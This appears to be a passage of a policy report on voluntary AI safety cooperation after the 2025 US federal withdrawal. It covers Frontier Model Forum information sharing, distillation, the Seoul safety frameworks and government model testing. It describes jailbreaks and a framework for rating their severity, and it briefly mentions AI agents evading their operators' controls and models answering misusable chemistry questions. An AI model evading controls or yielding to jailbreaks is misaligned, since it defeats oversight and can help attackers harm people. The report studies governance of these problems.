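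The AI Safety Fund gives grants to outside researchers. The Frontier Model Forum's four founders set it up in late 2023 with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn, and the forum describes it as a $12 million initiative. One grant helped fund the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the non-profit SecureBio asks AI models 322 expert-checked questions about practical problems in virus research. A high score suggests that a model could help someone carry out dangerous laboratory work. Another grant supported a set of about 1,000 prompts that test whether models assist with bacterial weapons.

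The second round of grants is the forum's largest recorded expense in this period, but it is weak evidence that the companies were still willing to pay. The fund dates from 2023, and its managers were at least partly spending money that donors had contributed or promised while the Biden administration was in office. The forum says it will use the remaining money for narrow projects on urgent problems. A new contribution from the founders in 2025 would have been much stronger evidence, because they would have had to decide again that the research was worth funding.

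The fund also became less independent. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran it until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The forum then took over, so a body that AI developers control chose which safety researchers received the second-round grants.

### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 all six members signed an agreement to share sensitive information about dangers in their models. The founders had said at the launch that they wanted "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information among companies and governments. The forum reported in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that it had spent the past year working with members' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope and legal protections.

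The forum first tried briefing researchers at other companies when a member was about to publish findings that affected those companies, such as ways Anthropic had found to get around models' safeguards. This required little more than a list of the right people to contact. Sharing unpublished information was harder, because a company might expose its trade secrets or give regulators reason to suspect collusion.

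The agreement deals with these risks by restricting what members may share, who may receive it and what the recipient may do with it. Information has to belong to one of three categories:

- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, such as a jailbreak, which is a technique for getting a model past its safeguards;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including details about who is behind them;
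- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks or to act without human control.

Only members may receive the information. They exchange it confidentially through legal and technical arrangements that the forum designed to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Recipients may use it only for the nine purposes listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), which include testing models, improving safeguards, preparing for incidents and training models to be safer.

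Suppose Microsoft finds a prompt that makes several companies' models explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The prompt belongs to the first category, so Microsoft may send it to Google through the forum. Google may try the prompt on its own model, add it to its regular tests and generate training examples that teach the model to refuse. It may not use the prompt to improve the model's knowledge of biology, because that purpose is not on the list.

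Microsoft could also say nothing. The forum calls the agreement voluntary and says it "enables" signatories to share, and its published descriptions set no minimum. A company could sign, receive warnings from its competitors and never send one. In the model from the first section, the agreement lowers c, the cost of sharing, by settling the legal questions in advance, but it barely raises p, the chance that somebody notices when a company doesn't share.

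The timing is only moderately informative. The companies signed two months after the withdrawal began and within weeks of Vice President Vance's speech in Paris. If they had been negotiating only to please the White House, they could have dropped the project then without attracting much attention. But they had already done most of the work under the Biden administration, and signing a nearly finished agreement takes little effort. Their use of the agreement over the following year is more informative because all of it fell within the window.

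The Frontier Model Forum gave a brief account of that year in its *Progress Update* of February 2026. It reported that members had successfully shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, such as security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from an honest scientist or from somebody planning an attack. Its next priority was a trial of information sharing with companies outside the forum.

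The update omits most of what an outsider would need to judge whether the agreement works. It does not give the number of items shared, a breakdown by company, or how quickly a warning leads to a fix. The forum said in its May 2026 brief that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it described none of them and reported no check by anyone outside its membership. Keeping the jailbreaks themselves secret makes sense because publishing them would help attackers, but the forum could publish the total number of warnings exchanged without revealing any of them.

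The arrangement is also narrower than the one the founders described in 2023, which was to include governments. In May 2026 the forum was still exploring how to share information with government partners. Meserole told Congress that many developers have separate voluntary channels to federal agencies, including CAISI. Members have therefore built the part of the system that benefits them directly, while officials still depend on what each company chooses to tell them.

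### Sharing information about adversarial distillation

The members' next known joint project, which concerns adversarial distillation, protects their income more obviously. Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". Companies often do this to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. In adversarial distillation, a rival without permission sends many questions to someone else's model and trains its own on the answers, which can cost far less than developing the same abilities from scratch.

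American developers became alarmed about distillation after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Microsoft and OpenAI investigated whether DeepSeek had improperly extracted data from OpenAI's models. Public warnings followed a year later, all within two weeks. OpenAI wrote to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026, and Google published a report the same day. Anthropic and the forum both published on 23 February, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. The dates suggest, but don't prove, that the companies were coordinating.

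On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the forum to detect distillation attempts, much as cybersecurity firms exchange details of attacks. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, which carries the Bloomberg report, adds that OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the forum declined to comment. The companies want to detect distillation more effectively, identify those responsible and stop them. For instance, one company may see only a few thousand unusual requests from an account and not recognise their purpose until a competitor reports the same pattern.

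The companies stand to gain a lot of money. An anonymous source in the same report said US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit each year. That estimate is hard to check, and none of the three companies has shown how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. But even a loss of $10 million a year would exceed the forum's annual revenue.

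There is also a safety case for acting against distillation. Meserole told Congress that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. A hostile state could then use the copy against American targets, and if the copier releases the model openly, any criminal could do the same. These dangers would give a responsible company reason to act even if it lost no sales. But because acting against distillation protects both safety and sales, we can't tell from the companies' conduct how much the safety case matters to them.

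Washington also encouraged the effort. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an information-sharing centre, partly to deal with distillation, and officials have said they are open to helping companies share information. Joint work on distillation was new, and the firms seem to have started it during the window, but it was neither costly nor unprompted, because it protected their income and the plan had already called for it.

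The companies nevertheless limited their sharing because they were unsure what existing antitrust guidance allowed, and they wanted the government to clarify it, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. Rivals that share information about suspicious customers and then cut them off may appear to be agreeing on whom to serve. Two months later Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export control law, adding in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable".

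This is the clearest sign in the forum's record that its members needed something from government. They had a common enemy, a financial motive, an existing organisation and a year of practice at sharing sensitive information, but they still held back. They needed legal permission rather than officials to bring them together, and a government can give or withhold that permission without convening anyone.

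### A common scale for jailbreaks

Federal officials influenced the forum's next project more directly. In June 2026 Anthropic's model Fable 5 went out of service in a dispute involving the Trump administration and a jailbreak that Amazon had supposedly found. A week later, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* said it was still unclear whether the jailbreak was severe, or whether it was a jailbreak at all. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the forum, whose agreement would have allowed them to report a real jailbreak to each other privately.

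The dispute showed why companies and officials might want an agreed way to measure such flaws. Transformer cited a Politico report that Anthropic and the White House were developing common benchmarks for jailbreaks. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that by 3 July Fable 5 was available worldwide again and Anthropic had published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic said it was developing the scale with feedback from the government and partners in Project Glasswing, its programme with outside organisations on using AI for cyber defence.

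Under Anthropic's draft, assessors score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. If it scores zero on the first of these, the scoring ends there. Otherwise, the total gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it.

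Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been rated severe. The same discovery would score zero today because ordinary security scanners detect Log4Shell, so an attacker would gain nothing from the model's help.

By 10 November the forum had released its own version, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. It scores jailbreaks on capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, which are Anthropic's four questions under slightly different names. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the scoring system security teams use to rank software flaws. The announcement included praise from executives at five members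 but no statement from Meta.

The sequence of events suggests that government did much to bring about the framework. After clashing with the White House, one member drafted a scale with help from officials, and the forum then turned the idea into guidance for the whole industry. The companies had their own reasons to want a shared scale, which helps them decide which flaws to fix first. But they had exchanged jailbreaks for more than a year without publishing one, and the first draft appeared within weeks of the Fable dispute.

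The framework is still preliminary, and the forum is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026. The forum has not yet established whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. If two competent teams can rate the same technique two levels apart, the scale will do little to settle the next dispute.

### Independence and weight

The forum can hardly act as an independent check on the companies that fund and oversee it. Its operating board has six people, one from each member company. Four have job titles in policy or public affairs, and none has the title of safety researcher. In 2023 the founders promised an advisory board of people with diverse backgrounds, but the forum's current description of its governance lists only the executive director and the operating board.

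The forum answers doubts about its independence by saying that it provides public benefits and follows its policy against lobbying. It is registered under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for business associations. Meserole said in his testimony that he would not advocate specific policy measures because he wanted the forum to remain a trusted source of information.

That answer is only partly convincing. A ban on lobbying limits what the forum says to legislators, but it doesn't change who pays for the forum or sits on its board. The forum also comes close to giving policy advice. Later in the same testimony, Meserole urged policymakers to strengthen existing information channels "rather than creating entirely new channels". In its May 2026 brief, the forum recommended that governments define reportable incidents narrowly, allow companies time for thorough analysis, and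 avoid rules under which voluntary sharing would trigger a duty to report. There are respectable arguments for each of these positions, though they are also what an AI developer would want. The case for the last is the strongest, because companies will share less if every warning may lead to regulatory action.

The forum has little power over its members. Its entry conditions are stricter than those of the chemical industry's Responsible Care, because applicants must show a record on safety before they join. But its published terms include no regular inspections after that and no penalty for a company whose standards slip. King and Lenox identified much the same weakness in Responsible Care. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments, yet the forum's account of its work contains no public criticism of a member.

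Members may still take the forum's guidance seriously. Their own specialists help write it, so it probably reflects what the companies can do, and the forum contributes to the work of formal standards bodies. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* reported that every member had published a safety framework that treats advanced cyberattacks as a key risk. Some members had reasons to do so that were unrelated to the forum, so it is hard to say how much credit the forum deserves.

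### Why the forum lasted

The simplest explanation for the forum's survival is that it is useful and requires little of its members. They pay small fees and accept guidance that nobody enforces. In return they get warnings about attacks on their models, help with problems they would otherwise have to solve alone, and an answer when politicians ask what they are doing about safety. They have no reason to leave just because a new president is less interested.

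Another explanation is that the forum kept working on subjects that the new administration still cared about. It concentrates on cyberattacks and on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and CAISI's evaluations cover many of the same subjects. The forum commented on CAISI's plans in March 2026, as it had in December 2024, when CAISI had a different name. Its focus has also narrowed. Its current list of mandates omits the 2023 objective about climate change and cancer. Judging by their titles, two of its eight issue briefs before the withdrawal were mainly about biology or cyberattacks, compared with five of the ten since.

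These explanations are compatible, and most of the evidence fits both, but some of it favours the first. The forum was already working on biological and cyber risks in 2024, so it did not adopt them to please President Trump. During the window it also published work with no special connection to weapons, including a report on third-party assessments and a brief on whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. The companies also signed the sharing agreement four months before the AI Action Plan, when they had heard the vice president's speech and could not be sure how much safety work the administration would welcome.

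Shared priorities probably helped in a different way, by limiting the political risk of membership. The administration had withdrawn support from AI safety work in general, but it had no obvious reason to object to a group trying to stop hackers, bioterrorists and Chinese imitators. The forum therefore shows that companies can keep up cooperation that demands little of them while the White House is indifferent or mildly approves. It never faced a government that wanted it to stop. If officials had treated the exchange of information as collusion, the legal risk alone might have ended it, and the companies' caution over distillation suggests that they knew this.

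## The Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, including what it would do when a model reached dangerous capabilities. France hosted that summit in Paris in February 2025, three weeks after the federal withdrawal began. Anyone can check whether a company has published a document, so the Seoul promise left a clearer record than most of the White House commitments.

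The series of summits that included Seoul began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, the Seoul commitments drew on safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The governments' contribution was to set a deadline and get 13 other companies to promise to adopt such frameworks too.

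### What the companies promised

AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text of the commitments in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories must set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They must explain how they chose the thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them. They must also describe how they will keep risks below the thresholds and what they will do if they can't. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

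Suppose a company decides that it won't tolerate a model that can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, and tests show that its new model can do this. The company trains the model to refuse and adds filters, then asks testers to get around these safeguards. If the testers succeed and the company has no better safeguards, it must not release the model. If the company also can't prevent the model from being stolen, it should stop development as well.

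That promise could be very expensive, but the companies kept a good deal of control over when it would apply. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". There is no penalty for a breach, and nobody is assigned to check for one. The signatories also said that their approaches might change as the science developed, and that they would publish any changes and the reasons for them.

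Unlike the July 2023 pledge, the commitments cover models that match the most advanced ones, not only those that exceed them. A company with no such model could still argue that it had no severe risks to manage, although the promise to publish has no exception for such a company.

Nine of the 16 companies had already signed the White House commitments. The Seoul text restates all eight of those commitments in the same order, so the main addition for these companies was the safety framework.

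### Who published, and when

Four more companies signed in February 2025, bringing the total to 20. By December 2025, 12 of them had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research organisation, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023.

| Period | Company | First framework |
|---|---|---|
| Before Seoul | Anthropic | September 2023 |
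| | OpenAI | December 2023 |
| | Google, through Google DeepMind | May 2024 |
| Between the summits | Magic | July 2024, before it signed |
| | Naver | 2024, after Seoul |
| Around the Paris summit | Meta | February 2025 |
| | xAI | February 2025, as a draft |
| | Amazon | Early 2025 |
| | G42 | Early 2025 |
| | Cohere | By mid-February 2025 |
| | Microsoft | By mid-February 2025 |
| Later | Nvidia | By May 2025 |
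| None by late 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | None |
| | IBM | Only a summary of its existing practices |
| | Samsung | Only a framework for AI that runs on devices |

Some of these dates are firmer than others. The first three and Magic's come from *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which counted no other frameworks as of September 2024. METR confirmed in August 2024 that Google's, like the other two, came before the Seoul commitments. The references in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) date Amazon's framework to 2025 and Naver's to 2024. Since the rubric paper did not count Naver's, Naver either published it late in 2024 or had a document that did not meet the paper's definition of a framework.

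The best check on the frameworks around the Paris summit comes from The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit that graded the 16 original signatories against a deadline of 10 February. Six of them got an F. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also has no full framework for six of the original signatories, so the other ten had very probably published something by the time the grades came out on 19 February. Nvidia was still missing from a copy of METR's list from before mid-April 2025, but the total had reached 12 by May, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025).

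The Midas Project found that ten of the 16 companies had not fulfilled every part of the Seoul commitments. Meta and xAI were among the ten, even though both had published safety frameworks. The highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic.

### What the dates suggest

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published safety frameworks before the Seoul commitments set a deadline for them. Anthropic is the clearest case because it published before the first summit, at Bletchley, but it did so two months after making promises at the White House, while officials were preparing for the summit. OpenAI published the month after Bletchley. Google published no more than 20 days before the Seoul announcement, and a company that knows a summit is coming has an obvious reason to have a framework ready. The dates show that these companies would write frameworks without a government deadline, but they are weaker evidence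 that the companies would have done so without any government interest.

The deadline seems to have prompted much of the publishing by the other 13 companies. At most one of them, Naver, published in the first few months after Seoul. Six more had published by about mid-February 2025, at least four of them in the first seven weeks of that year. None of the remaining six published a full framework in the rest of 2025. If companies had been writing frameworks whenever they found them useful, one or two of those six should have published later in the year.

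The White House had no part in that deadline, and by February 2025 it had turned against this kind of work. Four of the six companies that published around the Paris summit are American: Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The White House would hardly have objected if they had missed the deadline. On 7 February, MLex (2025) reported that two more American companies, Nvidia and Magic, had signed the commitments, along with MiniMax and 01.AI from China. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows an update that day to add signatories. This is fairly good evidence that convening by foreign governments still influenced American companies after the federal withdrawal.

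This evidence is not conclusive. The companies had eight months to prepare while President Biden was in office, and publishing a nearly finished document takes little effort. Magic had published its framework seven months before it signed, so signing took even less. European officials were also drafting a code of practice that would call for similar documents, and a company that expected to need one anyway had little reason not to publish it in time for the summit.

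Eight of the 20 signatories had no full framework, even though writing one took modest effort, since it could be short and vague, as several were. In the model from the first section, p was close to 1 for this promise, because anybody could see that a document was missing. The penalty these eight companies expected must therefore have been close to zero. Mistral, a French company, missed the deadline even though it fell at a summit hosted by its own government.

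*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a safety framework, but also that some signatories from other countries hadn't either. Most of the eight that hadn't published were smaller developers or companies whose main business is not developing AI. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum published, compared with six of the 14 other signatories. The forum's entry conditions may have helped, though its members also have more staff to write a framework and get more criticism if they don't.

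### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company could meet the deadline with a framework that left out the central promise of the Seoul commitments. In METR's December 2025 count, nine of the 12 frameworks had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Fewer than a third of the signatories had therefore published a framework with every element of that promise.

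The thresholds also differ widely because each company chose its own. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while xAI's framework concerns events that could cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. According to the index, xAI has no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to a decision about deployment, so setting them lower may have little effect.

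*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk it will accept. Most described pausing with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and they usually left the final decision to their own executives.

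Those industries had decades to develop their methods, so low scores are partly to be expected. But a company that copied the best practice from each of its peers would score 54%, which suggests that the median company could do much better without inventing anything. The study also measures what companies wrote, which may be less than they do or more than they will ever have to do. G42, which is not a leading developer, scored 90% for committing to annual external audits, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises when they are under less pressure to carry them out.

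### How OpenAI and Anthropic changed their frameworks

The two companies that wrote the first frameworks both later weakened them. On 15 April 2025, OpenAI issued the second version of its Preparedness Framework, with a new clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

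The argument for such a clause is that safeguards on one model protect few people once criminals can use another company's model that has none. The policy Anthropic was still using in late 2025 had similar wording. Anthropic wrote that if competitors lacked equivalent safeguards, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", and it might lower its own requirements.

Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, by dropping its pledge to pause unilaterally. It had described the original policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic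 reasoned that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. They called this a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks generally. The institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change. Axios cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns.

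Stelling and colleagues object more specifically that if each company measures its risk against what competitors do, one company that lowers its standards lowers the baseline for everybody. Suppose two developers each have a dangerous model that they would hold back if the other did the same. Each sees the other preparing to release, concludes that its own model would add little extra risk, and releases it. Both models are then on the market, even though each developer followed its framework.

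The companies' argument is much stronger for a developer that is behind than for one in the lead. Holding back a model achieves little if a more capable one is already available without safeguards, but a leading developer's model can do things that no other model can. Anthropic's distinction between having a significant lead and not having one is consistent with this reasoning. However, Anthropic itself decides how large its lead is, when it would lose a lot of money by finding that the lead is large.

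Other companies loosened their wording with less explanation. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework and found that the newer one allows the company to use "marginal risk increases relative to competitors" to justify deployment. The older version had no such provision, though in it Google warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the August 2025 version, it dropped that commitment and replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it "may" do so.

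Under the Seoul text, companies could change their approach if they publicly explained why. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with extensive public reasoning for dropping its pledge to pause, but found no clear justification for the changes Google and xAI made. Anthropic therefore met the condition for changing course, even though the pledge it dropped was much of the point of the Seoul commitments.

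### Did the federal withdrawal cause the retreat?

The timing fits, since OpenAI added its clause three months after the withdrawal began and Anthropic dropped its pledge 13 months after, both within the window. The earlier model also predicts that a firm will abandon costly promises, such as a pause, first.

But the companies' explanations concern competition from rivals, which would have been fierce under any president. The Frontier Model Forum made the same case in 2025, warning that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. Companies have an interest in blaming competition, because it sounds better than saying they were no longer under scrutiny. Still, the explanation is plausible, and the clauses they wrote depend on what competitors do, not on who is in the White House.

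Government could also have mattered less directly, by getting competitors to stop at the same point so that pausing put a company at less of a disadvantage. At Seoul, 27 nations and the European Union set out to develop shared risk thresholds before the French summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The United States was one of them, but nine months later it refused to sign the joint statement in Paris. Common thresholds with American backing would have answered the companies' main objection, but after January 2025 the companies had little reason to expect such thresholds. This is the most plausible way the American withdrawal contributed to the companies' retreat, though none of the evidence shows that Anthropic or OpenAI would have kept its pledge if governments had agreed on thresholds.

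New laws have pushed companies to write more about safety, even as the largest of them promised less about stopping. By 2026 Anthropic had a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its obligations under European law and American state law. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

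### Who followed up

Governments did little in public to check whether the companies had met their commitments. On the day of the announcement, Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). The UK government's page about the commitments records one update since then, the addition of new signatories in February 2025.

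Non-profits did the checking instead. METR lists the companies that have published frameworks but does not endorse the contents. The Midas Project graded the frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute still tracks them. In July 2026 the institute reported that Mistral and Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, had no framework more than two years after promising one. It listed Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and Google DeepMind's, OpenAI's and xAI's as still in progress. Its listing for Anthropic relied on the company's own answer to a survey.

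Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, but it told Axios that the ratings penalise open models. It said that customers can download its models and add the safety controls they need, and that outsiders can examine the models. That is a reasonable argument about how to make a model safe, but it doesn't explain why Mistral signed a promise to publish a framework and then didn't.

Governments seem to have asked less of companies on severe risks at the later summits. The joint statement in Paris was an agreement among governments, and that summit mattered to the frameworks mainly because it was their deadline. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index tracks companies' records on several voluntary commitments, including the Seoul promises and the European code of practice, but none from Paris or New Delhi.

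One official effort, the G7's Hiroshima process, did ask companies to report on their safety practices. In February 2025 it opened a voluntary reporting scheme with a long questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment, security and incidents. The OECD publishes every answer in full. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI submitted substantive reports in 2025, after the White House had lost interest in such efforts. Meta, Mistral and xAI did not submit reports.

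## Testing of models by government and by a rival firm

A company takes a bigger risk by letting outsiders test its models than by publishing a safety framework, because testers may find faults that it missed or would rather not discuss. OpenAI and Anthropic have both let CAISI, the federal government's testing unit, test their models, and for a few weeks in the summer of 2025 they also tested each other's. Only the CAISI testing needs a government, so comparing the two arrangements helps show what officials contribute.

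### The agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, announced separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It would receive their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart and suggest safety improvements to the companies. It announced no minimum testing period and claimed no power to delay a release. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding, according to Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024).

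The American and British institutes then jointly tested two models before release: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They published the results in November and December 2024. The tests focused on biology, cyberattacks and software development.

Government did more here than for the White House commitments. Officials had to create the institute, which they did after President Biden's executive order of October 2023, and staff it with people who could test a frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the testing as an attempt to mirror the safety institutes in Britain and the European Union.

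The companies may also have wanted to head off legislation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the agreements came during a growing push for regulation, including a controversial bill in California. A developer facing possible legislation had good reason to show that voluntary testing worked. As with the July 2023 pledge, the government invited companies to cooperate while they faced the threat of regulation.

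### Testing after the withdrawal

In June 2025 the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the institute's name. It kept the testing but narrowed its purpose. In 2024 the institute had promised research "across a range of risk areas", while the 2026 announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, is mostly about national security. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that the institute, now called CAISI, had by then renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit the Trump administration's priorities.

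Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own agreements on 5 May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with some or all of its safeguards removed. With safeguards in place, the model might refuse to help with a cyberattack, and testers wouldn't learn what a criminal could get from it after a jailbreak, or a foreign government after stealing it. Staff from other agencies may join the tests, which can take place in classified environments, and they give feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

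The number of companies with agreements grew from two to five, and the amount of testing probably grew too. The first agreements were less than five months old when the withdrawal began and about 20 months old in May 2026. At a steady rate, roughly 10 of the 40 evaluations would have come before the withdrawal and 30 after it. But NIST gave no dates for the evaluations, so there could have been a pause in early 2025. The total may also include assessments of models that were already on sale, which are less of a burden on the developer.

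The continued participation of OpenAI and Anthropic through 2025 is better evidence than the three new agreements of companies' willingness to cooperate with an indifferent White House. The new agreements came 16 days before President Trump had planned to sign the broader version of his June order, so the companies that signed them may have been preparing for that order.

CAISI was weak. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The government hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the post still had no permanent holder in November. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular systems. Two former officials said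 its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think being closer to the president might bring CAISI more money.

By October 2026 the unit had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and was still working on evaluations. That month Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to developers, published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions written with the unit's help. Their partnership dates from February 2025, weeks after the withdrawal began, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that the information could be misused.

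CAISI also helped to write ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents evade their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the practices draw on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models. CAISI continued to test models and give general advice, but it no longer told the public how individual models had performed. This secrecy made participation less risky for the companies, since a bad result was less likely to embarrass them.

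### What the June 2026 order added

The executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to "covered frontier models" for 30 days before deployment, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Under the order, the National Security Agency would administer classified benchmarks.

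Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation. That may be true of the White House, but CAISI, which is part of the same administration, had announced its 40 evaluations four weeks earlier. The order built on work that the companies were already supporting.

The 30 days could nevertheless make testing more burdensome for companies. The agreement announced in 2024 let a company hand over a model shortly before launch. If a company finishes a model and then waits a month, a rival may release first. The company could give the government an unfinished version to avoid some of the delay, but testers would then be examining a different version from the one customers receive.

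Officials finalised the framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so it is hard to say how much it has changed. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, argued that the public should not have to trust AI on the word of institutions.

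The order's history also shows how fragile White House convening can be. According to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), Trump pulled the broader version after technology leaders had assembled for the signing ceremony. The CAISI agreements were in force that day and did not depend on his signing it.

### Why companies kept giving CAISI access

Fear of federal rules probably encouraged voluntary testing in 2024, but it is a poor explanation for testing in 2025, when the administration was resisting such rules. The threat of regulation returned in 2026. By September there was a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require developers to submit new models to independent evaluators, and three senators were working on another that would let the commerce secretary test models before release. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI*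 (2026) reported that OpenAI was said to support both. A company that accepted voluntary tests only to avoid compulsory ones would be unlikely to support these bills, although it might have hoped to influence their terms.

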